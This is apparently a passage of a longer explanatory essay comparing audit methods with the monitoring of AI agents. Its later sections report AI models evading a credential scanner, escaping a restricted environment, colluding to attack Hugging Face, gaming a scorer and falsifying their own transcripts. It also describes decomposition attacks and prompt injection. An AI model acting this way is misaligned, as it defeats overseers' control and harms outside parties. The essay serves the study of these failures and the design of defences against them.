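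In 1998, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that companies deliberately recorded errors within a set percentage and then defended them as immaterial. Materiality, he said, "is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent", as quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The SEC's accounting staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which allowed companies and auditors to start with a percentage threshold but not to treat a misstatement as immaterial just because it fell below that threshold.

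Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million and it earns $98 million. A false entry of $2 million changes profit by only about 2 percent, but it hides the missed forecast. The Journal of Accountancy (1999) lists this kind of misstatement among the bulletin's examples, along with one that turns a loss into a profit. It describes deliberate small errors that make earnings look steadier as one of the more widespread abuses the bulletin addressed.

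The staff argued that managers who falsify a figure to manage earnings presumably think the difference will matter to investors, and that this is evidence that it does. They did not claim that intent makes every misstatement material. The argument is convincing for a finance chief who is $2 million short of a forecast, but weaker for a clerk who invents a $300 expense because he has lost a receipt, since the clerk is probably thinking about his supervisor rather than investors.

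Even an immaterial misstatement can be illegal if it is deliberate. Federal law requires public companies to keep books that reflect their transactions in reasonable detail, and this duty does not depend on materiality. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert*, whether a deliberate misstatement breaks the law depends on its significance, the cost of correcting it and how clear the accounting rules are. FindLaw's *SEC Issues Staff Accounting Bullentin On “Materiality” In Preparing Financial Statements* explains that an auditor who discovers an illegal misstatement, however small, must report it to the appropriate managers and the board's audit committee.

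Like the structuring offence, these rules let a small item count because of the purpose behind it, which the auditor usually has to infer.

### Errors that build up over several years

An error can also be spread over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates its expenses by $20 a year for five years, each time adding $20 to a recorded debt it doesn't owe. Suppose materiality is $50.

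| Year | Error made this year | Accumulated error in the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

Under the rollover method, a company tests only the error's effect on each year's profit, which is $20 every year, so it never has to correct anything. The iron curtain method tests the error accumulated in the balance sheet, which passes $50 in year 3 and reaches $100 in year 5.

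The rollover method in effect has an aggregation window of one year. The iron curtain method has no fixed window, and it needs no special system for adding up the years because each year's balance sheet starts from the last one. But it can count an error only while it remains on the balance sheet.

Some companies had used the one-year method until the accumulated error was so large that correcting it in one year would have materially changed that year's profit. The SEC staff rejected their argument that they should therefore leave the wrong amount in the balance sheet permanently.

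The iron curtain method can also miss an error. If the company removes the whole $100 debt in year 5, the balance sheet is then correct, so the method detects no error. But only $20 of the correction belongs to year 5, so that year's profit is $80 too high.

In the bulletin's second example, a company records $110 of this year's revenue in the previous year and $50 of next year's revenue in this one. This year's revenue is therefore $60 too low, while the balance sheet is wrong by $50. If materiality were $55, only the rollover method would catch the problem.

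The staff therefore told companies to use both methods and adjust their accounts if the misstatement is material under either one. When correcting an old error all at once would materially distort the current year's results, as the $80 would here, the company must correct the earlier years' figures, even though the error was immaterial in each of those years. It can do so the next time it publishes those figures, without amending its old reports.

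The bulletin is a staff interpretation, not a formal SEC rule. It first applied to fiscal years ending after 15 November 2006. AS 2810 also requires auditors to consider the effects of misstatements from earlier years.

### Testing every journal entry

All these totals depend on the auditor finding the misstatements first. One way to look for them is to test the full set of journal entries. A journal entry records a transaction or adjustment as equal amounts in two or more accounts. The test usually works like this:

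1. Export every journal entry for the year from the accounting system.
2. Check that the list is complete. For each account, the opening balance plus the listed entries should equal the closing balance.
3. Apply filters that pick out entries with unusual features.
4. Investigate the entries that the filters select, using documents and interviews.

In step 2, suppose the equipment account opened at $40 million and closed at $46.9 million, but the listed entries add up to only $6.2 million, so entries worth $700,000 are missing. Gaps in the entry numbers may show which ones. This check would have been useful at HealthSouth, where the auditors relied on lists from the company. Like sampling, the check can't find a bill that nobody recorded.

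The filters flag entries with features that US auditing standards associate with fraud. These include entries made by executives who rarely make them, unexplained entries at the end of the period, entries in rarely used accounts, and odd combinations, such as an increase in equipment matched by an increase in revenue. Auditors also look for entries made at night or at weekends, and for amounts just below the limit at which a second person must approve them.

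A single entry of $4,900 means little, so the auditor can group entries by employee, supplier and week, as reviewers do with government purchase cards. Nine entries of about $4,900 from one employee to one supplier in a week look more like a single purchase of about $44,100.

Testing every entry produces many false positives. Suppose a ledger has 500,000 innocent entries and the auditor uses five filters, each of which independently selects 2 percent of them. Together, the filters will select about 48,000 entries, far too many to investigate. If she looks only at entries that two or more filters select, about 1,900 remain, but she will miss any false entry that only one filter selects.

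The real number would probably be higher than 1,900 because the filters are not independent. An accountant who closes the books each month may work late, make entries at the end of the period and post to rarely used accounts, all for good reasons. The auditor could reduce these alerts by comparing the accountant's entries with those from earlier months, though a fraud that has gone on for years would then look normal.

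Filters can make an auditor more likely to select a false entry, but not more likely to recognise that it is false. At HealthSouth, filters might have picked out the entries that staff typed in by hand, but the auditor might then have received another forged invoice.

Both the US and the international standards on this work are changing. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules on technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to examine a company's data in an audit. The rules apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to select items for investigation must consider whether those items reveal misstatements, weak controls or a risk she had overlooked, so she can't simply clear them one by one.

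The revised international standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires the auditor to obtain evidence that the set of journal entries is complete. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose year starts in January, it first applies to the audit of the 2027 financial year.

### Benford's law

Auditors can also test the amounts in a ledger as a group. In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit, and fewest begin with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with the digit d:

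P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This pattern arises when amounts are spread over a wide range and tend to differ by percentages rather than by fixed amounts. An invoice total that starts at $1,000 begins with 1 until it doubles to $2,000. One that starts at $9,000 has to grow by only 11 percent to reach $10,000, so a total growing at a steady percentage rate begins with 9 for much less time than it begins with 1.

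Suppose a ledger has 10,000 genuine entries that follow Benford's law exactly. Somebody then adds 300 false entries between $4,500 and $4,999 to stay under a $5,000 limit, so all the false entries begin with 4.

| First digit | Share under Benford's law | Expected in 10,300 entries | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 3,101 | 3,010 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 1,814 | 1,761 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,287 | 1,249 |
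| 4 | 9.7% | 998 | 1,269 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 816 | 792 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 690 | 669 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 597 | 580 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 527 | 512 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 471 | 458 |

The ledger has 271 more entries beginning with 4 than expected, an excess of 27 percent. Chance alone would typically change this count by about 30. The auditor can narrow the search by testing the first two digits, using the same formula with d from 10 to 99. She would expect about 471 entries to begin with 45 to 49 and would find 758, 61 percent more.

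This resembles the bunching estimate, but the prediction comes from Benford's law instead of a fitted curve. It also mixes in amounts unrelated to the limit, since $47 and $47,000 both begin with 47. Once the auditor suspects a $5,000 limit, she would do better to count the entries just below it.

The same 300 entries would go undetected in a ledger with a million others, because the excess would still be about 271, but chance would typically change the count by about 300. The auditor would have to test smaller groups, such as each employee's entries.

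The test can also raise a false alarm when legitimate amounts don't follow Benford's law. A company that charges most of its customers $49 a month will have far more entries beginning with 4 than the law predicts. Rents may all fall in a narrow range, and employees with a limit on hotel expenses may choose rooms that cost just under it. A small set of entries may also depart from the law by chance.

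Real ledgers often depart from Benford's law. In a 2010 study by Roger Debreceny and Glen Gray, the first digits of journal entries differed from it in all 29 organisations examined. A test that flags every organisation doesn't help an auditor decide which ones to worry about, though a large excess in one account may still be worth a look. A ledger that follows the law may still contain a few large false entries, because they would hardly change the digit counts.

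### Evidence on whether whole-ledger tests find more fraud

Many organisations already use this kind of analysis. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, found that 82 percent of the organisations it surveyed for its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* used at least one kind of data analysis against fraud. About half searched for unusual items or used automatic warning rules. These figures don't measure how well the methods work.

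As with money laundering, nobody knows how much fraud the real data contain, so researchers often add fake entries and count how many a program finds. In a 2017 study, Marco Schreyer and colleagues did this with two sets of real journal entries. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the entries, then flagged those it reconstructed badly, because unusual entries should be harder to reconstruct.

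The network produced fewer false positives than the methods the researchers compared it with, but its F1 scores were only about 0.33 and 0.17. If it found every artificial entry, an F1 of 0.33 would mean that about four in five of its flags were wrong, and 0.17 would mean about nine in ten. That error rate might be acceptable if it flagged only a few hundred entries out of several hundred thousand. However, the researchers made the artificial entries unusual, and a real fraudster may avoid doing so.

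Evidence from real frauds is more encouraging but much harder to interpret. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), frauds at organisations that actively monitored and analysed their data had a median loss of $70,000 and a median duration of nine months, compared with $150,000 and 16 months at organisations that did not.

Organisations that monitor their data may have lower losses because they are better run. All 18 controls that the ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. The median loss was 53 percent lower with data monitoring and 50 percent lower with a code of conduct. A written code is unlikely to halve losses by itself, so much of both differences probably comes from something else about the organisations.

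Organisations also do most of the monitoring in these figures themselves, during the year. An auditor who applies the same filters to the ledger after year-end can't stop a fraud in its second month.

### How frauds come to light

Most of the frauds in the 2026 report were discovered in other ways. Tips first revealed the fraud in 43 percent of cases, internal audit (the company's own checking department) in 15 percent, and management review in 13 percent. Automated monitoring did so in 3 percent and external audit in 2 percent, although 83 percent of the organisations had external audits.

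The figure for external audit is low partly because of which frauds the report covers. The ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026) draws on 2,402 usable cases, each the largest workplace fraud an investigator had recently finished examining. Employees stole or misused assets in 90 percent of them, with a median loss of $100,000. Many of these thefts would be far below materiality at a large company, and auditors don't plan their work to find them. Only 6 percent of the cases involved false financial statements, with a median loss of $1 million.

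Journal-entry tests would have found little in many of the cases. Investigators reported that the fraudster had created false journal entries in 9 percent of cases and altered existing ones in 6 percent. False or altered paper documents were much more common.

In the previous edition of the report, external auditors first detected 3 percent of the frauds. *Fighting Fraud* (McGowan and McNeal, 2024) goes further in defending the audit profession and argues that this low figure means the system is working, because employees, managers and internal auditors should find a fraud before the external auditor arrives. McGowan works for the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, and McNeal works for the ACFE.

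The order they describe makes sense, but the figure can't show that the system works. It would be just as low if external auditors missed nearly every fraud that others had missed. Judging the auditors would require knowing how many frauds were still hidden when they began work, and the survey covers only frauds that somebody eventually found.

The frauds that external auditors did find were large. Among cases with a known loss, the median was $334,000 for frauds first detected by external audit, compared with $138,000 for those first detected by tips. This fits the idea that external auditors are a last line of defence, though it rests on only 37 cases. McGowan and McNeal report that, of the frauds external auditors found in the 2024 data, 58 percent were detected through standard audit procedures and 33 percent through questions about fraud.

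More than half of the tips in the 2026 report came from employees, who can know that a delivery never arrived or that a colleague invented an invoice. Their tips can therefore help expose false entries that look genuine on paper. But somebody must be willing to follow up a tip with people outside the suspected group, which did not happen when Michael Vines emailed HealthSouth's auditors.

The evidence that fraud training encourages tips is weaker than the ACFE suggests. It reports that employees whose organisations provided fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that led to detection. It bases this on the finding that 71 percent of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29 percent had not. But 67 percent of all the organisations in the study trained their employees, so about 67 percent of the whistleblowers would have had training even if it had no effect.

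## Monitors that read an AI agent's whole sequence of actions

Auditors add up small misstatements to find harm that no single entry shows. People who supervise AI agents have a similar problem when harm is visible only across several of an agent's actions.

An AI agent is usually a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, running in a loop. At each step, the model reads its task and the record of everything that has happened so far, then writes a message or uses a tool, such as a web browser or an email account. The software adds the result to the record for the next step. Researchers call the full sequence of actions and results a trajectory. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads an agent's actions and flags or stops harmful ones. It can judge each action separately or read the whole trajectory.

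### Where harmless-looking steps come from

In a user-split task, which researchers call a decomposition attack, the user hides a harmful goal from the agent by splitting the task into smaller requests. A fraudster who wants to send a company a false invoice might ask an agent to list the company's suppliers, copy an invoice layout and write a polite payment reminder. Office workers make requests like these every day.

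In an agent-made plan, the user asks for something legitimate and the agent finds an unacceptable way to do it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to solve a problem but tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into pieces that the scanner did not recognise.

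When a user splits a task to avoid review, a monitor can look for the split in both the user's requests and the agent's actions. If the agent planned the split itself, the requests are innocent, so the monitor can detect the plan only from the agent's behaviour. The agent's written reasoning may help, since it can contain the whole plan. In OpenAI's example, the model wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner.

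### Experiments with split tasks

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied tasks that users split into steps in a 2025 workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*. They collected 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud and harassment, and divided them into steps that seemed harmless. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 50 percent of the harmful tasks when given them whole but only 10 percent when given them in steps.

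The researchers then used leading models as monitors, asking them to judge from the steps whether the user's intentions were malicious. The monitors' accuracy was up to 86 percent, but it fell sharply when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless steps. Simple changes to the monitors' instructions and combining several monitors did not reliably help. More capable models were not consistently better.

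The group's later paper, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Its dataset contains 4,634 tasks, made up of questions, requests for images and agent tasks. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time on average. The researchers then added a monitor that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives. With carefully written instructions, a small, cheap model used as the monitor stopped 93 percent of the attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, two models from 2025, while cutting costs by 90 percent and delay by half.

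This monitor also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks, which had defeated the monitors in the workshop study. The difference probably comes from the instructions, since the workshop study used off-the-shelf models with only basic changes to their prompts. The researchers call the defence "surprisingly easy", but the harmful agent tasks in their dataset contain only three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

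A high defence rate also means little without a false positive rate, because a monitor that blocked everyone would stop every attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the group's monitor instructions on the same group's agent tasks, using Gemma 4, a Google model from 2026. Each monitor could flag at most 10 percent of harmless runs. Two versions of the instructions still caught 94 and 95 percent of harmful runs.

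Ten percent is far too high for most real services. Misuse is rare, so nearly all the flags would be wrong, as with banks' alerts on structuring. A company could use such a monitor to choose runs for a closer check, but not to block users automatically.

Newer agents remain vulnerable to splitting. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that state-of-the-art agents often refused whole harmful tasks but were significantly less likely to refuse the split versions.

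### One action or the whole sequence

Pramod and colleagues also compared monitors that read different amounts of the same run. They had Gemma 4 play an agent carrying out the split tasks and write the results of its tool calls. As the run progressed, each monitor gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and flagged it when the score reached a threshold.

The researchers also checked when the first flag came. In each harmful run, they marked a window from when the agent first committed to something harmful until the action that achieved the user's goal. In one run of about 70 messages, the window went from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 could not have been based on anything the agent had done, and one at message 71 would have come too late to prevent the harm.

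| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole sequence, for the purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole sequence, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a model picks from the sequence | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole sequence cut the share of missed runs from 22 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. The monitor that read one message at a time still caught most runs. The user's requests may each look innocent, but the agent has to turn them into actions, and in many of these runs it did something openly harmful well before the last request. Reviewing single actions is therefore a useful first check on tasks that a user has split up.

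Most of the badly timed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps. Early flags in these runs still stopped tasks that would have ended in harm. The timing figures are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results. Choosing the threshold beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

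Monitors also flagged runs in which the agent did nothing harmful. The researchers made copies of the harmful runs in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies. These flags are mistakes if the monitor's job is to stop the agent, because the agent had already refused, but they may be useful if the job is to find users who keep trying to get an agent to do harm.

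The monitor that looked for a harmful purpose in the tasks as a whole had a more serious weakness. It did no better than chance when the harmful instruction came from an outsider, such as in an email the agent read. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action separated these runs from harmless ones almost perfectly. Neither test involved a plan the agent made itself, but the user's requests are innocent in that case too, so judging actions seems the safer choice.

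All these runs are synthetic. One model wrote every action and tool result, and other models marked where the harm began, so the comparison between monitors is more reliable than the percentages.

### What happens on longer runs

Rereading everything becomes expensive as a run grows. If all steps are equally long, a monitor that rereads the sequence after each of n steps reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

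steps in total. For seven steps that is 28, but for 1,000 it is 500,500. Software can avoid much of this work by storing its calculations on the part it has already read.

Each rereading also gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose that at each step it has an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless run. It would flag about 10 percent of harmless runs with 100 steps and 63 percent of those with 1,000. The real figures would be lower because consecutive readings are almost identical, so their errors would tend to coincide, but a threshold that suits short runs could still cause frequent interruptions in long ones.

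Much of the evidence on length comes from studies of ordinary mistakes rather than harm. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were about 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate at judging individual steps on the longest quarter of trajectories, and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. The method in *DeFA* (2026) for finding the step that caused a failure picked the exact step in 46 percent of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17 percent of runs with 33 to 130. Even 17 percent is much better than guessing, and a monitor can stop a run without knowing exactly which step went wrong.

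*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests safety monitors on runs of 2 to 64 turns. In one test, the researchers kept the deciding fact out of the transcript, so accuracy stayed at about 50 percent at every length. In another test, which gave the monitors more information, most of the seven handled longer runs. But two that were nearly perfect on short runs did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-run scores didn't predict this. A company would therefore have to test its own monitor on runs as long as those its agents produce.

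### Linking sessions and accounts

Many agents start each session with no record of earlier ones, so a user can put each part of a split task in a different session. A monitor that reads whole trajectories then reads each part in full but never together with the others.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a task helps an attacker. They gave nine models from 2025 and 2026 two harmful tasks, one involving a fraudulent login page and the other an improvised weapon, and counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7 percent of attempts succeeded when the whole task was in one message, 26 percent when the parts followed each other in one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part had its own session. Results varied widely between models. Splitting made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and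 GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the items on the weapon checklist under any of the three conditions.

To detect such tasks, Isak and Dressman list the components each kind of attack requires. A model reads the agent's output from each session and marks the components it contains. The detector then combines the marks for each user, as in this invented example of an attack with four components.

| | A | B | C | D |
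|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Session 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Session 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Session 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| User's total | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The user has obtained three of the four components, and the detector raises a flag if that fraction exceeds the threshold the company has chosen. Unlike the cumulative-sum method for deposits, the detector counts each component only once, and its total never falls. An unrelated session, like the second one here, does not change the total.

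Isak and Dressman compared this component-list detector with two others on 336 cases. A detector that judged each session alone found 44.6 percent of attacks. One that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions found 72 percent, and the component-list detector found 75 percent. For all three, about 95 percent of the flags were correct. Linking sessions made a large difference. The gap between the two linked methods is only about five attacks if half the cases were attacks, and chance could easily explain it.

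A detector that keeps only some messages can discard the evidence of an attack. When the researchers repeated the messages from one session 25 times, the copies could displace other evidence from the 20 places, and the share of attacks that this detector found fell from 59 to 43 percent. The results were noisy, however, and with 15 repeats it found 71 percent. In Isak and Dressman's test, adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the detectors, although they argue that such sessions dilute the signal in a compressed history.

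A component list can find only attacks that an expert has already described. It may also flag more innocent people over time, because a user's total never falls. For example, a web developer might build a login page one month and write code for sending emails the next, and both are also useful for fraud. The test doesn't show how often this would happen, because its harmless cases were public chatbot conversations and failed attacks, not years of one professional's work.

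A monitor that reads every session can still miss attacks spread across them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged sessions separately with one that read the full log in order. Both found about half as many attacks when the signs were visible only across sessions, although the full log fitted easily within the model's reading limit. A monitor that read only the 50 fragments that seemed most important did better than both. This supports selecting evidence before judging it, but the benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each part and uses one family of models, and Azarafrooz works for a security company.

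*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes large amounts of activity readable. The system summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. One automated click on an advertisement is harmless, for example, but an overview of an account might show that it does nothing except click on advertisements. Anthropic uses the system to protect a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. The researchers call the work early research with room to improve.

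### An espionage campaign in separate tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of a user splitting up a task. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually and assigned them to separate Claude agents. The software also kept track of the overall attack and combined the results. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages.

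As well as splitting tasks, the operators falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, which would make even a suspicious task look acceptable. With the same explanation, the activity might also have passed a monitor that read a full session.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Investigators then spent ten days determining the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as they found them. They reviewed activity over time and across accounts, which no single session would have shown. But detection came too late to prevent a handful of intrusions, and a slower attacker would have been harder to notice.

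Anthropic often reviews activity account by account. For example, it summarized the activity on each of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators start from suspicious activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. The summaries cover only accounts that Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many users avoided detection by spreading a task across several accounts.

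### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI had designed the model that broke up the login credential to work by itself for very long periods. In another incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. On its own, the final upload might have looked like an ordinary contribution. A monitor needed the earlier instruction to recognise the problem.

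OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better.

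To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no numbers, and the model may not have attempted the same thing in the replay. OpenAI had also developed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so the test provides little evidence about how they would handle new kinds of plans. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but it continued to adjust the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

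Letting the user decide what to do about an alert makes sense when the agent made the plan, because the user knows what they asked for and usually doesn't want the agent to break the rules. An alert about a task the user may have split has to go to someone else, such as the company's own investigators, because the user would be the one hiding the goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using a particular weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together on ways to trick the program that scored their results. Some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about the scoring.

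METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Agents made this plan and shared the work of carrying it out. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and then a weakness in the site, another confirmed the weakness, and a third ran its own code on the company's servers. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine contained work traceable to that coordinator. A monitor that read one of these trajectories in full could have found misconduct, but not how large the project was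 or what the other agents did with the results.

The incident is weaker evidence about steps that look harmless. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because the test was about hacking, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. Reviewing each action on its own might therefore have stopped much of the attack. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report does not show whether a trajectory monitor would have done better.

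To reconstruct the attack, the investigators matched messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. At least 96 transcripts were false in places, because agents had found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but a monitor that relies on the transcript could miss a more careful deception. An independent record that the agent cannot change would make such deception harder.

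The investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. Their summaries could also leave out the most important point. One analysis agent, which had the transcript, described how another agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

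## Where the comparison between finance and AI agents holds and fails

Adding up deposits can reveal that one was split, because the total is the same whatever order they are made in and whoever makes them. The comparison with finance is weakest here, because the harm from an AI agent's actions often can't be added up this way. Researchers have published arguments about combined harm and agents' identities, but the parallels with finance in record-keeping, purpose, adaptation and false positives are inferences from the law and from experiments on agents.

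### Harm that does not add up

Harm is additive if several actions together do as much harm as the sum of what each does alone. For three actions a, b and c, it is non-additive if, for example,

h(a) = h(b) = h(c) = 0, but h(a, b, c) > 0.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of making a drug, where each step may be harmless but the full sequence may be illegal.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 computer tasks built around this condition. In one, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. People shown single pages from such tasks flagged 2 of 144 from harmful versions and 3 of 144 from harmless ones, so reviewing pages individually did not distinguish the two.

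A reviewer might try to make harm additive by scoring each action. Suppose three actions together cause $90,000 of damage and any two cause none. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a definition under which a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Leaving out any one action would have prevented the whole loss, so under this definition each action scores $90,000 and the total is $270,000. If each action instead scores a third of the damage, the total is correct, but any two actions score $60,000 even though they cause no damage by themselves.

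### Twelve purchases and a running total

An AI agent's spending can be added up just as a person's can. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 at a time without a manager's approval, and the agent makes twelve purchases of $450 in one month, or $5,400 in all. Each purchase is under the limit, so checking them one at a time would allow all twelve. If the company also sets a monthly budget of $2,000, its software refuses the fifth purchase, which would raise the total from $1,800 to $2,250.

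Payment standards for agents now include budgets like this. In the Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, a user approves a mandate, a digital permission that limits what an agent may buy. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a range for the size of each payment and a separate, optional budget for all payments under the mandate. The budget allows a payment only if

new payment + sum of earlier payments ≤ budget.

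A mandate with a $500 limit per payment and no budget would allow all twelve purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires fixed code, not a language model, to check the limits, so an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. The bank's daily cash total only triggers a report, but a budget stops the payment, so nobody has to work out why the agent split the purchase.

However, the budget covers only one mandate. A user who approves two mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has allowed $2,000 of spending. Mastercard has published another open specification, Verifiable Intent, which also supports budgets, according to a draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body.

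Several companies may also need to share the running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. Its first three purchases may fit the budget and the fourth may push the total over it, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo (2026), the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, proposed in September that payment companies check and update a shared record of what the customer authorised. Banks lack such a record when a customer splits cash between them. The proposal is a draft, and nobody has to adopt it.

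### Three changes that matter together

Now suppose an agent manages a company's computer systems and makes three changes in a week.

| Day | Change | Possible ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Gives an outside contractor's account access to the customer database | The contractor is starting a project |
| Wednesday | Keeps access records for one day instead of 90 | Storage is expensive |
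| Friday | Schedules a nightly export from that account to an outside server | The project needs current data |

Together, the changes send customer data out of the company every night and delete the evidence a day later. They have no amounts to add up, and counting them doesn't help either, because three routine changes to access rights would also count as three.

The company could instead write a rule that names the combination, such as an alert when one database gets new access, shorter records and a new export within a month. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a published rule of this kind. It aims to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

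- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check. An email assistant that reads spam, searches the inbox and sends messages has all three, so a malicious email could make it forward private messages to the attacker. The rule would not require a check on the database changes, though, because the agent could make them without reading anything untrustworthy. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to protect against other problems, such as agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

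A company can't write a rule for every combination of actions. If an agent can take 50 kinds of action, there are 19,600 possible groups of three. The main reason to have a model read the history is that it can detect combinations nobody listed. When Zhou and colleagues gave models all the relevant pages of a task and let them reason before answering, their answer was to stop in 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of harmless ones.

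### Whose actions to add together

A bank adds up cash by conductor and by beneficiary. For an agent, the conductor is roughly the software that acts, and the beneficiary is the person or company it acts for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin" identity, and liken it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. "Thick" identity means telling the AI agents themselves apart, which is harder because they can copy themselves, split and merge.

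An agent can get around a budget by copying itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200. In the purchasing example, three copies with $2,000 each could make four purchases apiece and complete all twelve.

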